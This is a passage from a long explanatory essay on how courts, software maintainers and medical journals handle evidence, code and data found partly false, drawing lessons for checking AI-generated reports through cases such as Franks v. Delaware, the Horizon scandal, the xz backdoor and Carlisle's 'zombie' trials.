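These outcomes differ partly because federal judges have a lot of discretion, and they disagree about whether a bad source should keep an expert from the jury or merely give the other side something to ask about. The number of false citations doesn't explain the difference, since Sawyer had ten and Hancock three. Honesty doesn't explain it either, since Provinzino excluded an expert whom she believed. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), in a Supreme Court brief supporting a company that wanted stricter screening, describes a similar split among appeals courts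 over the facts behind an expert's opinion. According to the brief, two courts always leave such challenges to the jury, while five first require the judge to find that the expert probably has a sufficient basis. If that is right, the same flawed report could reach a jury in Boston but not in Tacoma.

### The removal test

A judge can avoid the choice between keeping everything and rejecting everything by taking out the false part and looking at what is left. American courts do this with search warrants. Police who want a warrant must swear to facts that give probable cause, a good reason to expect evidence of a crime in the place they want to search. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a man accused of rape said that the police had misreported conversations with two people at his workplace. The Supreme Court held that a defendant may challenge such statements and set out a procedure:

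1. The defendant must prove that a statement was false, and that the officer knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth.
2. The judge sets the false statement aside and reads the rest.
3. If the rest still gives probable cause, the warrant stands. If it does not, the judge excludes whatever the search found.

Suppose that, to get a warrant, an officer swears that an informant bought drugs in a flat on Monday, that the officer watched two buyers leave with packets on Tuesday, and that a neighbour complained about visitors at night. If the officer invented only the informant, the sighting of the two buyers may well be enough to support the warrant, but if the officer invented the buyers too, the neighbour's complaint alone almost certainly is not enough.

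Judges apply the first step strictly, so an officer's innocent or negligent mistake does not invalidate a warrant. A reader of a report has no reason to copy that restriction, because a wrong figure cannot support a conclusion, whether someone invented it or mistyped it. Many lower courts have extended the test to omissions. They add the missing fact to the officer's statement and ask whether there would still have been probable cause. A reader who finds that an AI dropped a condition from a contract can likewise put the condition back and reread the contract.

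*Hennepin County v. Department of Health and Human Services*, from August 2026, shows that a doubtful source can matter little to a decision. Two counties and two non-profits challenged new federal conditions on grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. One condition required programmes to teach "body literacy", which the department defined as understanding how the body works when healthy. A declaration filed with the challenge said that five of the seven articles cited in the department's notices could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be invented, and three resembled articles in other journals.

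Judge Christopher Cooper called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" and blocked the conditions while the case continues. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) discusses the studies in only one short passage of its 61 pages. Cooper ruled mainly that the conditions were too vague, that several of them went against the evidence, and that the department had not explained its change of policy. All of those grounds would remain without the passage about the studies. Even the criticism of body literacy would stand, because the department's own notice admitted a "near absence" of education standards on the subject, and nobody rebutted testimony that no suitable programmes existed. Citing the case as proof that fake references can defeat a government policy therefore overstates it.

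The removal test has an important weakness, which is that it takes the remaining statements at face value. The false statement may be a reason to doubt them too. In the earlier worked example, finding one fabricated reference raised the chance that nobody had checked a document to 90%, with 10% of the claims wrong in an unchecked document and 0.5% in a checked one. Suppose the conclusion needs eight other claims and does not use the fabricated reference at all, so that it passes the removal test easily. If errors are independent within each kind of document, the chance that all eight claims are right is

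0.9 × 0.9⁸ + 0.1 × 0.995⁸ ≈ 48%.

The figure was 91% before the reader found the reference. The conclusion still has all its stated support, but the reader now has much less reason to believe that support. A reader should use the removal test to find the claims that matter and check them. If eight claims are too many to check, the reader can ask the author to document them.

### Independent sources and gaps in custody

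American courts apply a related idea to evidence that the police obtained illegally. They normally exclude such evidence and anything it led to, but admit it if the police also reached it by a lawful route that did not depend on the illegal one. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents broke into a Boston warehouse without a warrant and saw bales of marijuana. They left, obtained a warrant without mentioning the break-in or what they had seen, and returned to seize the bales. The Supreme Court held that the bales could be evidence if what the agents saw had neither prompted them to seek the warrant nor influenced the magistrate who issued it.

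The same questions apply to a doubtful figure. In the earlier bus report, a colleague who takes the passenger numbers from each town's official counts has an independent source, even if the model invented its numbers and happened to be right. A newspaper article with the same numbers may not be independent, because the journalist may have copied them from the report. The article in *Concord* also had an independent source, because a person had found it before Claude was asked to format anything. The error in the citation therefore could not have affected the choice of article.

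Courts treat missing records more leniently. Prosecutors who rely on a bag of drugs usually try to show its chain of custody, meaning who held it from seizure to trial. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), a case about certificates from a state drug laboratory, Justice Antonin Scalia noted that gaps in the chain "normally go to the weight of the evidence rather than its admissibility". The jury hears the evidence and the criticism, and decides how much the gap matters.

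This is sensible because a missing signature does not show that anyone tampered with the bag; someone may have forgotten to sign. Likewise, a report with no version history may still be accurate, though the origin of its passages is unknown. Evidence of actual tampering should be treated differently.

### One faulty source behind thousands of cases

Sonja Farak, a chemist at the state drug laboratory in Amherst, Massachusetts, provided that sort of evidence. She tested samples for criminal cases from 2004 until her arrest in January 2013, and for much of that time she was taking drugs from the laboratory. She began with its methamphetamine standard, a reference sample that chemists compare with an unknown substance. She later took other standards, as well as samples the police had sent in, and finally samples assigned to her colleagues.

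Prosecutors eventually agreed to drop the cases in which Farak had signed the certificate. In *Committee for Public Counsel Services v. Attorney General* (2018), the state's highest court went further. It dismissed all methamphetamine convictions that relied on tests at the laboratory while she worked there, and every conviction that relied on a drug test there from the start of 2009, whoever had signed the certificate.

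These limits follow how the damage could have spread. A colleague who never took drugs could still get a wrong result by comparing a sample with a standard that Farak had diluted, or by testing a sample she had already opened, so the chemist's name on a certificate was a poor guide to whether the result was sound. The dismissals did not cover colleagues' earlier tests for other drugs, because the evidence of tampering was weaker for those tests. In a mixed document, errors can spread in the same way from a table of exchange rates that the generator altered, or from the passenger numbers in the bus report.

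The court dismissed the cases because of doubts about accuracy and because of misconduct by both Farak and two state prosecutors, who had withheld evidence that her drug use went back much further than the state had admitted. The dismissals ruled out new prosecutions. Many of the samples surely did contain illegal drugs, and the court did not need to find otherwise.

From 1999 the British Post Office used accounting software called Horizon. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often accused the person running the branch of theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in such cases. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and a defendant without access to the software could hardly obtain any. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could make it show shortfalls that did not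 exist.

The Court of Appeal then applied something close to the removal test. In *Hamilton v. Post Office* (2021), it asked whether Horizon's figures had been essential to each prosecution and whether there was independent evidence that money had gone missing. It quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it and upheld three in which Horizon's reliability was not essential. A guilty plea did not automatically save a conviction. Many defendants had pleaded guilty because they could not explain the shortfall Horizon showed, so their pleas were based on the same faulty figures as the charges.

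Reviewing hundreds of convictions this way was slow, and many people who had lost faith in the courts never appealed. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute. Whether a conviction was quashed depended on when and where the alleged offence took place, what sort of offence it was and whether the branch was using Horizon, regardless of whether Horizon had supplied the evidence. Ministers acknowledged that this would probably clear some guilty people, and accepted that in order to clear the innocent ones quickly.

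### Accuracy, deterrence and fairness

One can judge how far a ruling depended on accuracy by asking whether the judge would have decided differently if someone had proved the contents correct. The three failed appeals in *Hamilton* depended on independent evidence, so the court was concerned with accuracy. In *Kohls*, the judge said that the declaration would be unacceptable even if its statements were true. Judges exclude drugs found in an illegal search to give police less reason to search illegally, even though nobody doubts that the drugs were there.

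Deterrence can justify a penalty much harsher than one error would warrant as evidence about the rest of a document. A judge who excuses two invented articles may encourage many other experts not to check their own citations, which does harm even if the first expert's opinion was sound. Like Hullman's argument about conferences, this reasoning doesn't help someone who only has to decide whether to use one report.

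Fairness also affects how sure one has to be. Suppose 95% of the certificates from a compromised laboratory are correct. An engineer might use test results of that quality to choose which samples to examine next, but a criminal court can't rely on them, because one defendant in 20 would have a conviction with no sound basis and no way to prove it. Courts also have to consider who had the chance to prevent the error. In the Amherst and Horizon cases, the state or the Post Office controlled the evidence and the accused did not, so it was reasonable for doubt to count against the side in control. An organisation that pays for a report can likewise let doubt about it count against its author.

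## How software projects treat code from a source they no longer trust

Programmers face the same problem while people are still running the doubtful program, but they have unusually good records. Large projects store every change, called a *commit*, with a date and a name. If the maintainers, who decide what goes into the program, stop trusting a contributor, they can usually list everything that contributor changed.

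A project that no longer trusts a contributor has three options. It can review the contributor's commits one by one and remove only the bad ones, which takes a lot of work and catches only what the reviewers notice. It can undo, or *revert*, all the contributor's commits, which removes the good ones too. Or it can go back to a version from before the contributor arrived, which also discards everything other people have done since, including their repairs.

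### The University of Minnesota's patches

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send a few deliberately flawed patches, or proposed changes, to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They wanted to see whether reviewers would notice the flaws, and then wrote a paper about these "hypocrite commits".

In April 2021 another poor patch arrived from the university, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, assumed the experiment had resumed. He prepared to revert 190 earlier commits from the university and listed 68 more that someone would have to examine by hand (Edge, 2021, *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*).

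The early evidence looked bad for the patches, but it didn't come from random samples. Another developer had examined four accepted patches by the author of the new one, who was under suspicion, and reported that three added security holes. Kroah-Hartman pointed out that other people had already reverted or repaired some of the 68, which he called proof that the submissions were "almost universally wrong". Commits that others have since repaired are bound to include many bad ones.

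The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of ten kernel developers, then organised a review of all the university's past work. One of the researchers, Lu (2021), quotes its report in his reply. It covers 435 commits:

| Result of the review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect, to be reverted and replaced | 39 |
| Incorrect, but already fixed or reverted by others | 25 |
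| No longer relevant, because the code had gone | 12 |
| Older than the research group, with no obvious problem | 9 |
| Incorrect, reverted at the author's request | 1 |

About 15% of the commits had been wrong and at least 80% were right. Reverting everything would have removed nine correct commits for each one that still needed fixing. Many of the correct commits fixed real bugs, which would have come back.

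Kroah-Hartman's original message, which Cook (2021) quotes, called for reverting everything first and reviewing it afterwards. In practice the maintainers reviewed first. Ted Ts'o, a member of the board, explained in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) that Kroah-Hartman dropped a revert whenever reviewers found the original commit valid. Another commenter wanted to revert everything suspicious at once to protect users. That makes sense if the changes are new and little depends on them, but these went back to 2018. The review took about two weeks, and the board thanked 85 developers for their help.

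Nobody found a deliberate flaw among the accepted commits. The University of Minnesota's statement (2021) confirms that only four patches belonged to the experiment and that one was valid. According to the board's report, reviewers caught the three bad patches and accepted the fourth. The researchers had meant that one to be wrong too, but they misunderstood the code and wrote a correct change. The maintainers removed it anyway, because the kernel does not accept contributions under false names. Like the judge in *Kohls*, they enforced a rule about conduct without finding the contents wrong.

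The board did not review another 435 commits from other contributors for comparison, so the 15% does not show that the university's work was worse than anyone else's. A second look at any large set of old commits would probably find some errors. Similarly, readers who recheck only the generated parts of a report can blame the generator for an error rate that the human parts share.

The announcements also confused deliberate flaws with honest mistakes. On 29 April, Kroah-Hartman was still writing that commits from the university had been submitted in "bad faith". When a developer asked whether the kernel community now owed an apology, Kees Cook of the advisory board left that question to Kroah-Hartman, but said he would have distinguished the intentional flaws from the unintentional ones. The full review was still a reasonable precaution, because someone who has deceived reviewers once may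 have done so before.

### The backdoor in xz

Most Linux systems include xz, a free program for compressing files. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone, when someone using the name Jia Tan began sending patches in 2021. Jia Tan gradually won Collin's trust and the right to publish new versions. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in early 2024, contained a *backdoor*, hidden code that would let whoever held a secret key run commands on certain servers. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

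Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered it because rejected remote logins on his test machine, which used to take 0.3 seconds, were taking about half a second longer. In his report, quoted in a message on the Openwall (2024) mailing list, he says that the bad versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux distributions. A distribution, such as Debian or Ubuntu, packages the Linux kernel with thousands of other programs.

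The project's public history included the hidden code, disguised as test data, but not the script that unpacked it, which was only in the archives that distributions downloaded to build the program. Jia Tan's standing also helped the backdoor spread. In Ubuntu's *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, someone who claimed to be an xz maintainer asked Ubuntu to adopt 5.6.1, describing it as a release that only fixed bugs.

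Debian's security team returned to version 5.4.5 on 28 March 2024, the day before Freund's report became public. The changelog on the Debian mailing list (2024) lists the replacement as "5.6.1+really5.4.5-1", a name that made computers treat the old version as an update. But Jia Tan had also worked on 5.4.5. In Debian's *consider downgrading xz-utils further*, a member of the security team called the revert an emergency stop-gap and said nobody yet knew whether earlier versions contained other steps towards a backdoor. Gentoo, another distribution, had already gone back to 5.4.2, and Debian's stable edition still had 5.4.1.

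Joey Hess, a former Debian developer, wanted to go back further, to 5.3.1. He counted at least 750 contributions by Jia Tan and argued that none of them was worth the risk of a subtle change that nobody had noticed. But even he acknowledged that Debian would then have to restore a later security fix. Other programs had also come to rely on features of the newer versions. Going back further removed more of Jia Tan's changes, but left a distribution with more old faults and incompatibilities to deal with.

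A user wrote in Arch Linux's *Backdoor found in xz 5.6.1* that Arch was most likely safe, because the malicious code seemed to run only in packages built for other distributions. The user still thought it sensible to revert xz, so that Arch would not supply software that malicious people had touched.

Collin went through Jia Tan's work commit by commit. His notes, published on the project's website, Tukaani, cover commits from December 2022 to March 2024 and mark most of them "OK". He found ordinary mistakes, such as a copying error, and identified the commits that had prepared, installed and updated the backdoor. He also found a stray full stop that had disabled a security feature by making the test for it fail. He no longer needed to judge the commits behind features he had removed.

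The notes are a good model for reviewing a mixed document, because Collin explains the doubtful cases and says what he did not check, including one whole directory. Both his review and the Minnesota review found most commits sound, but his is less reassuring because an attacker tries to make bad commits look like good ones, and Collin had already missed the backdoor once. Other people's reviews were therefore worth having too.

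According to its changelog, Debian moved to Collin's cleaned version, 5.6.2, on 15 June 2024, eleven weeks after the emergency revert. Until then, it used the old version while others did the review. An organisation with an earlier copy of a report can also use that copy while others review the later one.

### What the technical records establish

Programmers have built several kinds of record to answer questions like those the distributions faced. Each establishes something different about a program.

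The *commit history* shows what changed and in what order. In Git, the most widely used system, a commit's identifier is a fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous commit's identifier. Anyone who alters an old commit therefore changes all the later identifiers, and people with copies will notice. The author's name is less secure, because unless the commit is digitally signed, the name is whatever someone typed. The xz commits were unsigned, and Jia Tan had put at least one in Collin's name, with his agreement.

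A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists the components in a program and their versions. An organisation with complete SBOMs could search them for xz 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 to quickly find which of its products were affected. But an SBOM doesn't record whether a component is safe, so one made in mid-March 2024, before anyone had noticed the backdoor, would have listed those versions without any warning.

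Signed build records cover the route from the source code, which people write, to the finished program, which computers run. A system called in-toto works in three steps:

1. The project's owner signs a plan that names each stage, such as fetching the source, compiling it and packaging the result, and says who may carry it out.
2. Whoever carries out a stage signs a list of fingerprints of the files that went in and came out.
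3. Before installation, a program checks the signatures against the plan and confirms that the files leaving one stage are the ones that entered the next.

If someone swaps a file between two stages, the fingerprints no longer match. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a user can rely on the record of how a program was built. Its first build level requires that the record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate each build and keep the signing key away from the people and scripts that control the build, so they can't easily forge the record.

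These rules could have made the xz attack harder. If distributions had accepted only archives that a build service made directly from the public repository, those archives would not have contained the extra script, and Jia Tan would have had to put it where more people could see it. But if the plan had authorised Jia Tan to assemble the archive by hand, the backdoored version would have been certified as correctly made.

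With *reproducible builds*, independent parties compile the same source with the same tools and compare the results bit by bit. Developers first have to remove harmless differences, such as build timestamps. If the results match, nobody has tampered with just one of the copies. The method would not have caught the xz backdoor if everyone had started from the same compromised archive, since every build would have contained it.

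Code can be faulty even when the record of its origin is flawless. Jia Tan signed the bad releases with a valid key, as an authorised maintainer. In the Minnesota case, which was not an attack, dozens of the university's accepted patches were wrong even though the kernel's history correctly recorded where they came from.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" that even reading all of a program's source code may not be enough to trust it. People write source code, but a program called a compiler has to translate it before a computer can run it. Programmers often use an existing compiler to translate the source code of the next one.

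Thompson described changing a compiler so that when it translates the program that checks passwords, it inserts code to accept a secret password as well. Anyone reading the compiler's source would see this trick, so he added a second, which makes the compiler insert both tricks whenever it translates its own source. He could then delete both from the source, and the existing compiler would still put them into each new copy it made. Someone who read every line of source for the password program and the compiler would find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

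Reproducible builds do not protect against a corrupted compiler that everyone uses. David A. Wheeler developed a test for this that uses a second, unrelated compiler. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been corrupted, and builds are reproducible, the final result should be identical to what the suspect compiler produces from its own source. To pass the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways.

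Other documents can also be damaged after leaving a clean source, as the auditing standard was when an AI tool converted it for the web, so a reader has to check the version they will use.

### Rules for AI-written code

The Linux kernel document *AI Coding Assistants* makes the human submitter responsible for AI-generated code. That person must review all of it and add the line certifying the right to submit it, which an AI may not do. An AI that looks for bugs should try to reproduce any that aren't trivial, test its own fix and state what it could not test. According to the document, maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes".

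The Linux kernel's rule on disclosing AI help did not last. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the rule came out of a maintainers' meeting in 2025 and arrived with Linux 7.0. Patches made with AI help were supposed to carry an "Assisted-by" tag, which at first named the model. Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons for naming the model. Developers could find the commits it had helped to write if a copyright case went against it, or if it turned out to be prone to a certain type of security flaw. He did not know whether this would ever be useful.

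In July, Brauner (2026) proposed replacing the model's name in the tag with "LLM", because naming the model gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. After the change went through, a search could still find all patches with the tag but no longer those from one faulty model.

By October the tag was proving unreliable. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 carried it, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors had never heard of the rule, and others ignored it. If AI had helped with 40% of the commits, including all the tagged ones, it would have helped with 30 of every 90 untagged commits. A missing tag would then lower the chance of AI involvement only from 40% to 33%.

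The tag also didn't help reviewers much when it was present. Hildenbrand (2026) wrote that it left him "clueless" about how the contributor had used AI. Another developer on the Linux kernel mailing list argued that the rule penalised people who disclosed their use of AI, which would lead them to stop disclosing it. The experiments in which disclosure lowered trust suggest that this worry is justified. In July, Kroah-Hartman defended the tag on the same mailing list as a signal to review a patch differently, but by October he supported removing it.

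The current documentation no longer contains the requirement. According to a news report quoted in *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on the personal blog LPAR, maintainers still want to know how a patch was made and suggested putting this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. The post objects that when serious defects appear, it will be hard to tell whether generated code caused them. That is a loss, because a note in a cover letter helps the first reviewer but does not stay attached to the code. But the tag was already a poor tool for finding AI-assisted commits if it was missing from most of them.

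Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks projects should ask whether developers understand their code, whatever tools they used. By contrast, Gentoo banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, adopted a similar rule in 2025. A ban is as hard to enforce as a disclosure rule, but it gives honest contributors clear guidance.

### Defects in AI-written code

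Studies from 2025 and 2026 give maintainers good reasons to review generated code, although better models are now available. Veracode, which sells security testing, gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks in 2025 and found a security flaw in 45% of the results. It chose tasks with well-known insecure solutions, so the figure is not an error rate for ordinary code.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested AI coding on 200 tasks from real projects. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of them, but working and secure code for only 10.5%, so about five in six of the working solutions had a security flaw. These tasks were unusually risky, since human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities when they first did them.

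In 2025, CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, compared 470 sets of proposed code changes. It found an average of about 10.8 problems per set in those written with AI and 6.5 in the others. Some of the others may have involved undisclosed AI, which would make the true difference larger, but the programmers and tasks may also have differed between the two groups.

In 2026 the research group METR asked maintainers of three projects to judge AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed automated tests, even after METR allowed for their rejecting some human work too. Not every rejection meant the code was wrong, since maintainers also care about style and how easily others can modify the code, but passing the tests was not enough. Newer models probably do better, but code that models rewrite without being asked, as in the bug-repair experiments,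 still gives reviewers more to check.

### Which methods work for prose

Version history works almost the same way for documents as for code, provided the author saves a copy after each session. The equivalent of a bill of materials is a simple list of the datasets and documents behind a report, with their dates or versions. If a statistics office withdraws a table, the author can see which reports used it.

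Rebuilding from sources works for the parts of a document that follow fixed rules. In the bus report, two people could separately calculate the expected fare income from the towns' official passenger counts and compare their answers. Both have to start from the official counts, because if they use a table that the model extracted, they may agree on a wrong number, just as builders who start from the same compromised archive may produce matching bad builds. The method is weaker for text, because two careful people summarising the same interviews will write different sentences, though they can still compare the claims in each summary.

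Automated tests mostly do not carry over from code to documents. A programmer can run thousands of tests after every change, with almost no effort, to check that the program still gives the right answers in those cases. Software can check that a report's totals add up and that its cited works exist, but no automated test shows whether a paragraph describes its source fairly. Someone has to read both, and read them again if a model later rewrites the paragraph.

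## How research treats data and papers found false in part

A faulty paper stays in libraries and in other people's reference lists. A journal that learns of the fault can print a correction, or it can *retract* the paper, telling readers not to rely on it. The Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature* also describes a partial retraction, for a paper whose conclusions still hold without the faulty section. Judges apply the same removal test to search warrants. Where this test can't be used, a journal can demand the raw data and withdraw the paper if nobody can inspect them. It can also treat the author's other work as suspect.

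### Taking one hospital out of a cancer trial

The National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP), a network of cancer researchers run from Pittsburgh by the surgeon Bernard Fisher, tested whether women with early breast cancer needed a mastectomy, which removes the whole breast. Its B-06 trial randomly assigned more than 2,000 women to a mastectomy, a lumpectomy (which removes only the tumour and some tissue around it), or a lumpectomy with radiation. Survival was about the same in all three groups, and the trial helped to change how surgeons treat the disease.

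In June 1990 an assistant in Pittsburgh found two copies of one patient's surgical report from St. Luc Hospital in Montreal that differed only in the date of the operation, 19 June 1987 in one and 29 June in the other. Only one of the dates would have made her eligible for the trial. According to The Cancer Letter, auditors visiting the hospital the following January found two versions of another report, labelled "vrai" (true) and "faux" (false). Roger Poisson, the surgeon who enrolled the hospital's patients, had been altering records since 1977, mostly to get women into trials after a deadline had passed. Federal investigators examined 1,054 cases and found 115 falsifications, affecting 99 patients.

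The NSABP's auditors had been checking eight charts per hospital, however many patients it had enrolled. If 99 of 1,054 files are false, an auditor who checks eight at random and recognises every false date will still miss all 99 about 45% of the time.

Fisher, Anderson and colleagues (1995), in *Reanalysis and results after 12 years of follow-up*, analysed B-06 in three ways. The first analysis included all 2,105 randomised women, the second only the 1,851 who were eligible and had accepted their treatment, and the third only the 1,529 of these who came from hospitals other than St. Luc. Survival did not differ significantly between the treatments in any of them. Leaving out St. Luc removed 17% of the 1,851 women, which makes the margin of error about 10% wider (√(1,851/1,529) ≈ 1.10).

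A finding of "no significant difference" is easy to preserve after data are removed, though, because a smaller trial is less able to detect a difference. A finding that a treatment works is harder to preserve, and some of the NSABP's other trials had found that a drug helped. Fisher told cancer specialists in May 1994 that the results of all 14 affected trials held with or without St. Luc's data.

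Carol Redmond, the NSABP's chief statistician, thought the Montreal patients should stay in the main analysis. She argued that they were real women who had received real treatment, and that dropping them could hide late side effects (Cancer History Project, 1994). Nearly all the falsifications also concerned information from before randomisation. Poisson altered a date before the woman was randomly assigned a treatment, so the false date could not favour one treatment over another.

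That argument is good for the falsifications the investigators found, but a reader might still want to see the results without Poisson's hospital, in case he had falsified something they missed. Removing a whole hospital was also fair to each treatment, because the NSABP balanced the treatment groups within hospitals as well as across the trial.

The reanalysis assumed that the records from every other hospital were accurate. In a letter printed in The Cancer Letter's *NCI To Require Prompt Publication Of Data Affected By Falsification* (1994), Congressman John Dingell asked what confidence anyone could have in any NSABP data, given that its audits had failed to detect the fraud at St. Luc.

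The National Cancer Institute, which paid for the trials, responded by auditing 37 other sites. *The National Cancer Institute audit* (1995) covers 1,554 patients and five important items for each, such as treatment, recurrence and survival. Of these 7,770 items, the auditors verified 97.5%, could not verify 1.6%, and found that 0.9% disagreed with the NSABP's files. The verified share was similar for all three treatments, so the errors were unlikely to have favoured one of them. Both checks were necessary, because the removal test showed that the conclusion held without St. Luc's data, and the audit gave a reason to trust the remaining data.

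Fisher's reputation suffered far more than his results. The NCI had him removed as head of the project, and the National Institutes of Health labeled his papers "scientific misconduct" in its databases, as The Cancer Letter's *Added indignity* (2019) recounts. Federal investigators later cleared him. But he had been slow to disclose the fraud. His staff confirmed it in February 1991, and the public learned of it from a newspaper in March 1994. Fisher saw no need to alert the journals because the results had not changed, but readers of the original papers could not know that until he published the reanalysis.

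### When nobody can inspect the data

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 COVID-19 patients. It found that those who took the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine died more often. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company that said it collected records from hospitals around the world. The World Health Organization paused recruitment to the hydroxychloroquine part of its trial, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*.

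Other researchers soon questioned the figures, and the authors arranged an independent review with the consent of Sapan Desai, Surgisphere's founder and a co-author. The company then refused to hand over the full dataset, its client contracts or the report of an earlier audit, citing confidentiality, so the reviewers withdrew. The three other authors asked for the paper to be retracted, as Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) explain in their notice, *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine*. A second paper based on Surgisphere's data, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, was also retracted. Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020) admit in their notice, *Retraction*, that not all the authors had been given access to the raw data.

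The removal test was useless here because every figure came from one database, so removing the suspect data would have left the paper with no results. No one could check a sample of the records either without knowing which hospitals had supplied them.

Neither retraction notice says that the data were false. Confidentiality can be a genuine reason for refusing to share data, but it leaves readers with no more evidence than a dishonest excuse would. Auditors likewise count a payment with no paperwork as an error. Randomised trials soon showed that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients, but they used other data, so their findings did not restore the paper.

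Suspicion also spread to other work that used the database, reasonably, since the database was the source of the problem. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* describes an earlier preprint, also based on Surgisphere's data, that reported deaths among 0.7% of patients given the drug ivermectin and 18.6% of those not given it. *The Lancet* called for urgent reviews of the company's other research collaborations.

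### What the raw data reveal

Journals seldom ask for the raw data behind an ordinary trial. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them he also obtained *individual patient data*, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. He looked for copied blocks of numbers, impossible values and wrong calculations.

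| | Trials with patient data (153) | Trials without (373) |
|---|---|---|
| False data found | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| So bad that Carlisle called the trial a "zombie" | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) calls a trial a zombie if he thinks a journal would have retracted it had its faults emerged after publication.

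The gap between 44% and 2% overstates how much the spreadsheets helped Carlisle find false data, because he did not choose the 153 trials at random. At first he asked for patient data only when something looked wrong. From 2019 the journal routinely asked for them from the countries that submitted the most trials. Comparing the two periods partly avoids this problem. He found false data in 12 of 314 trials (4%) before the change and in 61 of 212 (29%) after it. False data probably did not become seven times as common, so most of the increase must come from having the spreadsheets, though he may also have become better at reading them.

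The verdicts are one person's opinion. Ioannidis (2020) points out in an accompanying editorial, *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, that Carlisle did not measure how often a second assessor would agree with him. "False" also includes honest mistakes, and the journal published two of the trials after the authors had corrected what seemed to be minor errors. But Carlisle certainly missed some false data. He noticed repeated sequences in one spreadsheet only in the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then explained that a medical student had made the numbers up. Ioannidis adds that the method catches crude fakes, such as large copied-and-pasted blocks, but would miss the work of a more skilful forger.

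These trials are hard to spot from the finished paper. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 trials from the later period. The 35 worst all had patient data available. They tended to have fewer authors, and each came from a single hospital or clinic, but nothing in the papers reliably distinguished them from the rest. The study used the verdicts the journal had already reached, so it is not independent confirmation.

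Reading the paper alone may detect little of the false data. If 20% of the 373 trials without spreadsheets also had false data, that would be about 75 trials. Carlisle, who is unusually good at detecting false data, found six, so his sensitivity would have been roughly 8%.

### Suspicion of the author's other papers

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors sets standards that many medical journals follow. Under its *Scientific Misconduct*, once someone has published a fraudulent paper, the validity of their earlier work "cannot be assumed". An editor can ask the author's university or hospital to vouch for the author's other papers in the journal, or can retract them. If neither happens, the editor can publish a notice that the validity of those papers is uncertain.

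Under the rule, after a fraud someone has to show that the author's other papers are right, whereas normally a critic must show that a paper is wrong. The rule does not imply that those other papers are probably false.

Some researchers have fabricated data in many of their papers. In 2012 Carlisle showed that the patient groups in trials by Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, had characteristics that chance would almost never produce. The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists then examined 212 of Fujii's papers. It found fabricated data in 172, cleared three and could not decide about 37. In the Netherlands, investigators found fraud in 55 publications by the social psychologist Diederik Stapel. They also found it in ten dissertations by students who had unknowingly relied on fraudulent data he supplied.

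These results come from a selected group, because an author becomes known for mass retractions only if investigators find fraud in many papers. Fujii's figures are therefore weak evidence about an author with one bad paper. Poisson falsified records for about 9% of the patients whose records investigators examined. An author's bad paper can also be someone else's fault, as it was for Stapel's students and for Fisher. Everything the dishonest person had a chance to alter needs checking, and a list of that person's papers is only a rough guide to what that includes.

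Comparing an author's papers can reveal faults that no single paper would show. The spreadsheets from three trials by the same authors shared some patients, with details such as age, height or weight changed. Carlisle noticed this only when he looked at the three spreadsheets together.

Carlisle also judged trials more harshly if their authors had submitted a zombie before, reasoning that the more suspicious he already was, the less false data he needed to discredit a trial. This is Bayes' rule, and it is sound as far as it goes, but suspicion can reinforce itself. Carlisle wonders whether he found more false data in Chinese and Egyptian trials partly because he expected to. He also knows he missed some false data, because he sometimes found more when he checked a spreadsheet a second or third time.

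Journals sometimes distrust papers because they went through the same process, rather than because they share an author. In April 2026 the editors of *PLOS One* retracted a paper on lung cancer surgery because it belonged to a series of submissions whose peer review they thought had been compromised, not because they had found anything wrong in the paper. *Retraction* (2026) states that the editors had no evidence that the authors were involved, and three of the authors disagreed with the decision.

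### Screening trials before a review uses them

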